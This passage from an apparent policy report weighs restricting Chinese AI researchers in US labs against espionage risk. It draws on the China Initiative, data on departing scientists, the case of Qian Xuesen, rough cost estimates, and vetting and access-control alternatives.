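A few weak prosecutions don't mean there was no espionage. The Justice Department ended the initiative on 23 February 2022, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Matthew Olsen, the official who announced this, said he had seen no sign that prejudice had driven prosecutors' decisions, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful impression of bias. The department went on prosecuting theft on China's behalf without the initiative, and charged Ding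 two years later.

### Scientists who left

*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used a database of publications to track scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States during these years. It identified them as people with Chinese surnames who first published in the United States and later gave an address abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions, gives the main results. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and were 75 percent higher after the initiative began. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 percent, which means the number going there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 a year to about 1,760.

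The initiative can't have caused all of this. Departures were already rising before 2018, Chinese universities were offering more money and better laboratories, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period. The counts don't show how many scientists stayed. Life scientists made up the largest group, so the figures are only indirect evidence about AI researchers.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a preprint, also reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, 72 percent of whom said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers. Among those with federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the scientists avoiding grants, 84 percent feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form, which is close to what happened to Hu. The respondents weren't a random sample, by the preprint's own account, and frightened people may have been more likely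 to answer. Still, 89 percent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

Investigations can reduce research even when nobody leaves. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, investigated grant holders' links with China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that after these inquiries, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences and their work had less impact. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the paper had lost their funding for several years.

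Lohn thinks policies like visa restrictions helped China. He spent most of his testimony to Congress's China commission warning about theft, but he also said that China's recruitment drive had "benefited from U.S. policies that repelled foreign talent".

### Qian Xuesen

The best-known example of this is Qian Xuesen, who came from China to the United States to study in 1935. He earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the Second World War he worked on rockets for the American military, which sent him to Germany in 1945 to question captured rocket engineers.

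In 1950, the year after he applied for citizenship, the government accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s and withdrew his security clearance. He denied it. When he tried to leave for China, customs officers seized his papers and immigration officers locked him up for two weeks. The government ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date. It let him leave in September 1955, during talks with Beijing about American prisoners.

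Qian's knowledge of particular American rockets was old by then, but he still knew how to plan a rocket programme, train engineers and choose which problems to work on first. He took charge of China's new missile research institute in 1956. Ten years later China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead, and in 1970 it launched its first satellite. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official during the affair, called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

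Qian didn't build China's missile program alone. The Soviet Union supplied missiles and advisers until 1960, and other scientists had also returned to China. ITIF (2025), a report by a technology policy think tank, mentions a 1950 letter from China asking Chinese scientists in America to return. Restrictionists can also argue that teaching him was the first mistake. But the United States got fifteen years of work from Qian before it turned on him, and he had applied for citizenship. People remember his case because it turned out so badly, so it can't show how often such expulsions backfire. But it shows that a long delay may protect the details of a design without protecting much of what an expert knows.

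### A count of careers

The Carnegie researchers' sample of 100 leading AI researchers from China gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. Ten moved from American institutions to Chinese ones, 87 stayed, and three went elsewhere. If the United States had barred all 100, it would have prevented the ten moves but lost the work of the 87 who stayed. The ban would have been worthwhile only if the average move did more than 8.7 times as much harm as the average person who stayed did good.

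Even that overstates the ban's benefit, because the ten could still have worked elsewhere. Most of the 100 would presumably have worked in China or a third country, so China might have ended up with far more leading researchers, though they would have had less American experience.

The best objection to this count is that it treats everyone as equally important. Yang Zhilin was one of the ten, and his company now makes the leading open-weight model. A founder like him could easily matter more than dozens of professors. But some of the 87 may be just as important to American labs. Two of the ten founded companies. If two of the 87 did something as valuable in the United States, they would offset the two founders, and the country would still lose 85 other careers to prevent eight moves. The ban might not have stopped Yang from building his company either, since DeepSeek's founder built a strong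 lab without studying abroad.

#### Spies who stay

The count leaves out people who pass on secrets without moving. Jacob Coxon's guess of a 90 percent chance of Chinese spies can be used to estimate roughly how many there are. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, 1,000 of them Chinese nationals, and that any spies are among those 1,000. A 90 percent chance of at least one spy then implies that each has about a 1 in 435 chance of being a spy, for an average of 2.3 spies. If each of the 1,000 does work worth $5 million a year, losing all of them would cost $5 billion a year, or more than $2 billion a year for each spy removed.

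That would be an absurd sacrifice to stop someone who overhears training tips, but it might be justified to stop someone who copies the weights of a model that can do AI research by itself. Anyone who expects such a theft has a serious argument for drastic measures. But the sacrifice is only worthwhile if the ban works, and an intelligence service that lost its 2.3 spies could approach the other 4,000 employees or hack the lab. The lab could also get most of the same protection by giving very few people, of any nationality, access to the weights.

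### A quarter to a third of the research

Matt Sheehan, one of the Carnegie researchers, told KrASIA that Chinese researchers do "one-quarter to one-third of the US AI research". He said nobody can know what percentage of people are spying, but he found it very hard to imagine that anything stolen could match a contribution of that size.

His estimate fits the available data fairly well. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S* reports that researchers originally from China made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States, up from 27 percent three years earlier. Americans made up 37 percent. These figures cover only people who publish at a leading conference, and a lab's most valuable work may never appear there. Many of the researchers from China also have green cards or US citizenship, so new visa restrictions would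 affect them only indirectly. If fewer people came from China, others would fill some of the places.

The earlier formula for the gap gives a rough estimate of the loss. In the AI Futures Project's model, a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips made progress 25 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, losing 30 percent of researchers would slow progress in methods by about 15 percent. With methods improving tenfold a year and compute growing fourfold, American labs would lose a little over a month of their lead each year. In the same best-guess case, the theft of every American method shortened their lead once, by 2.2 months, so losing the researchers would shorten it by as much in about two years.

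This estimate is rough. A student ban wouldn't remove 30 percent of researchers at once, and AI agents already do part of the work. The estimate also omits stolen model weights, which could matter more than methods. On the other side, it omits the work the lost researchers would do for Chinese labs.

The Quincy Institute, which favours a less confrontational foreign policy, makes a similar argument about the past four decades. It argues that people in Washington focus too much on whether American universities trained China's experts and not enough on how much the United States gained by keeping so many of them.

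### When companies can't get visas

Companies that can't bring a researcher to California may hire the same person somewhere else. The economist Britta Glennon studied how American multinationals responded to shortages of H-1B visas, such as the one after Congress let the annual cap fall from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Companies that depended most on these visas hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in China, India and Canada. On average they hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa refused. Jobs heavy in research and development moved the most.

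A refused visa can therefore send the work to the country the restriction is meant to keep it from. An office in Shanghai is also harder to protect than one in San Francisco, since Chinese police can enter it. The companies Glennon studied didn't hire abroad to replace the other 0.6 people per refusal, so some of the work was probably lost or went to workers already in the United States. Frontier labs may behave differently. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it would be more likely to hire in London or not at all.

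### Other ways to protect secrets

Faster green cards would remove some reasons people leave, such as having too little time to find a new sponsor after losing a job. Sheehan wants the government to make it easier for Chinese nationals with doctorates to work in the United States, and Lohn recommends using visas to attract and keep foreign experts. No study has measured how many departures faster green cards would prevent. A green card also removes the need for an export licence, so the few people who intend to steal could more easily see controlled chip designs.

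Restrictionists sometimes want to make people go home. The Federalist criticizes the Biden administration for dropping a rule in late 2024 that required many Chinese exchange visitors to spend two years in China before they could settle in the United States. Bringing the rule back seems a poor way to protect knowledge, because it would send people to China just after they had finished working in American laboratories.

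Toner proposes vetting individuals carefully. She told the Senate that labs need "a scalpel" rather than "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures". She wants them to be able to identify people who shouldn't see the most sensitive trade secrets and monitor those who do see them. State employment laws may discourage intensive checks, so she asked Congress to consider removing the legal barriers. Vetting works much better on a small group. The screen that wrongly flagged about 100 people in a whole company would flag only one in a team of 50, and a security officer can investigate one person properly. Vetting still can't predict who will change their mind later, which is why Toner's proposal includes monitoring.

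It would also be open to abuse. If a lab's security staff looked hardest at people with Chinese names, they would repeat the mistakes of the China Initiative and probably break discrimination law. They would also have paid less attention to the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room.

Limiting access by role avoids most of these problems, because the lab doesn't have to guess who is loyal. Engineers who maintain a billing system don't need to see the next model's training plan, wherever they were born. But these limits slow research, and they can't keep secrets from the people who invent the methods. If Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of the work, some of the most sensitive secrets will be their own ideas, and the lab's best protection is to give them good reasons to stay.

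Ding's case is a fair test of all these measures. A ban on Chinese students would have kept him out, since he came to California to study, but it would also have kept out nearly everyone else in Carnegie's sample. A faster green card would have made no difference, because he had one. Vetting before he joined would have missed him, though monitoring might have revealed the recruiter or his long absences in China. Restricting access to the documents he took would have helped most, if his lawyers were right about how many Google employees could open them. Prosecutors said he had pasted the text into a notes program and saved it as new files to avoid detection, so Google would have needed good software to catch him, which it could have used on everyone regardless of where they were born.
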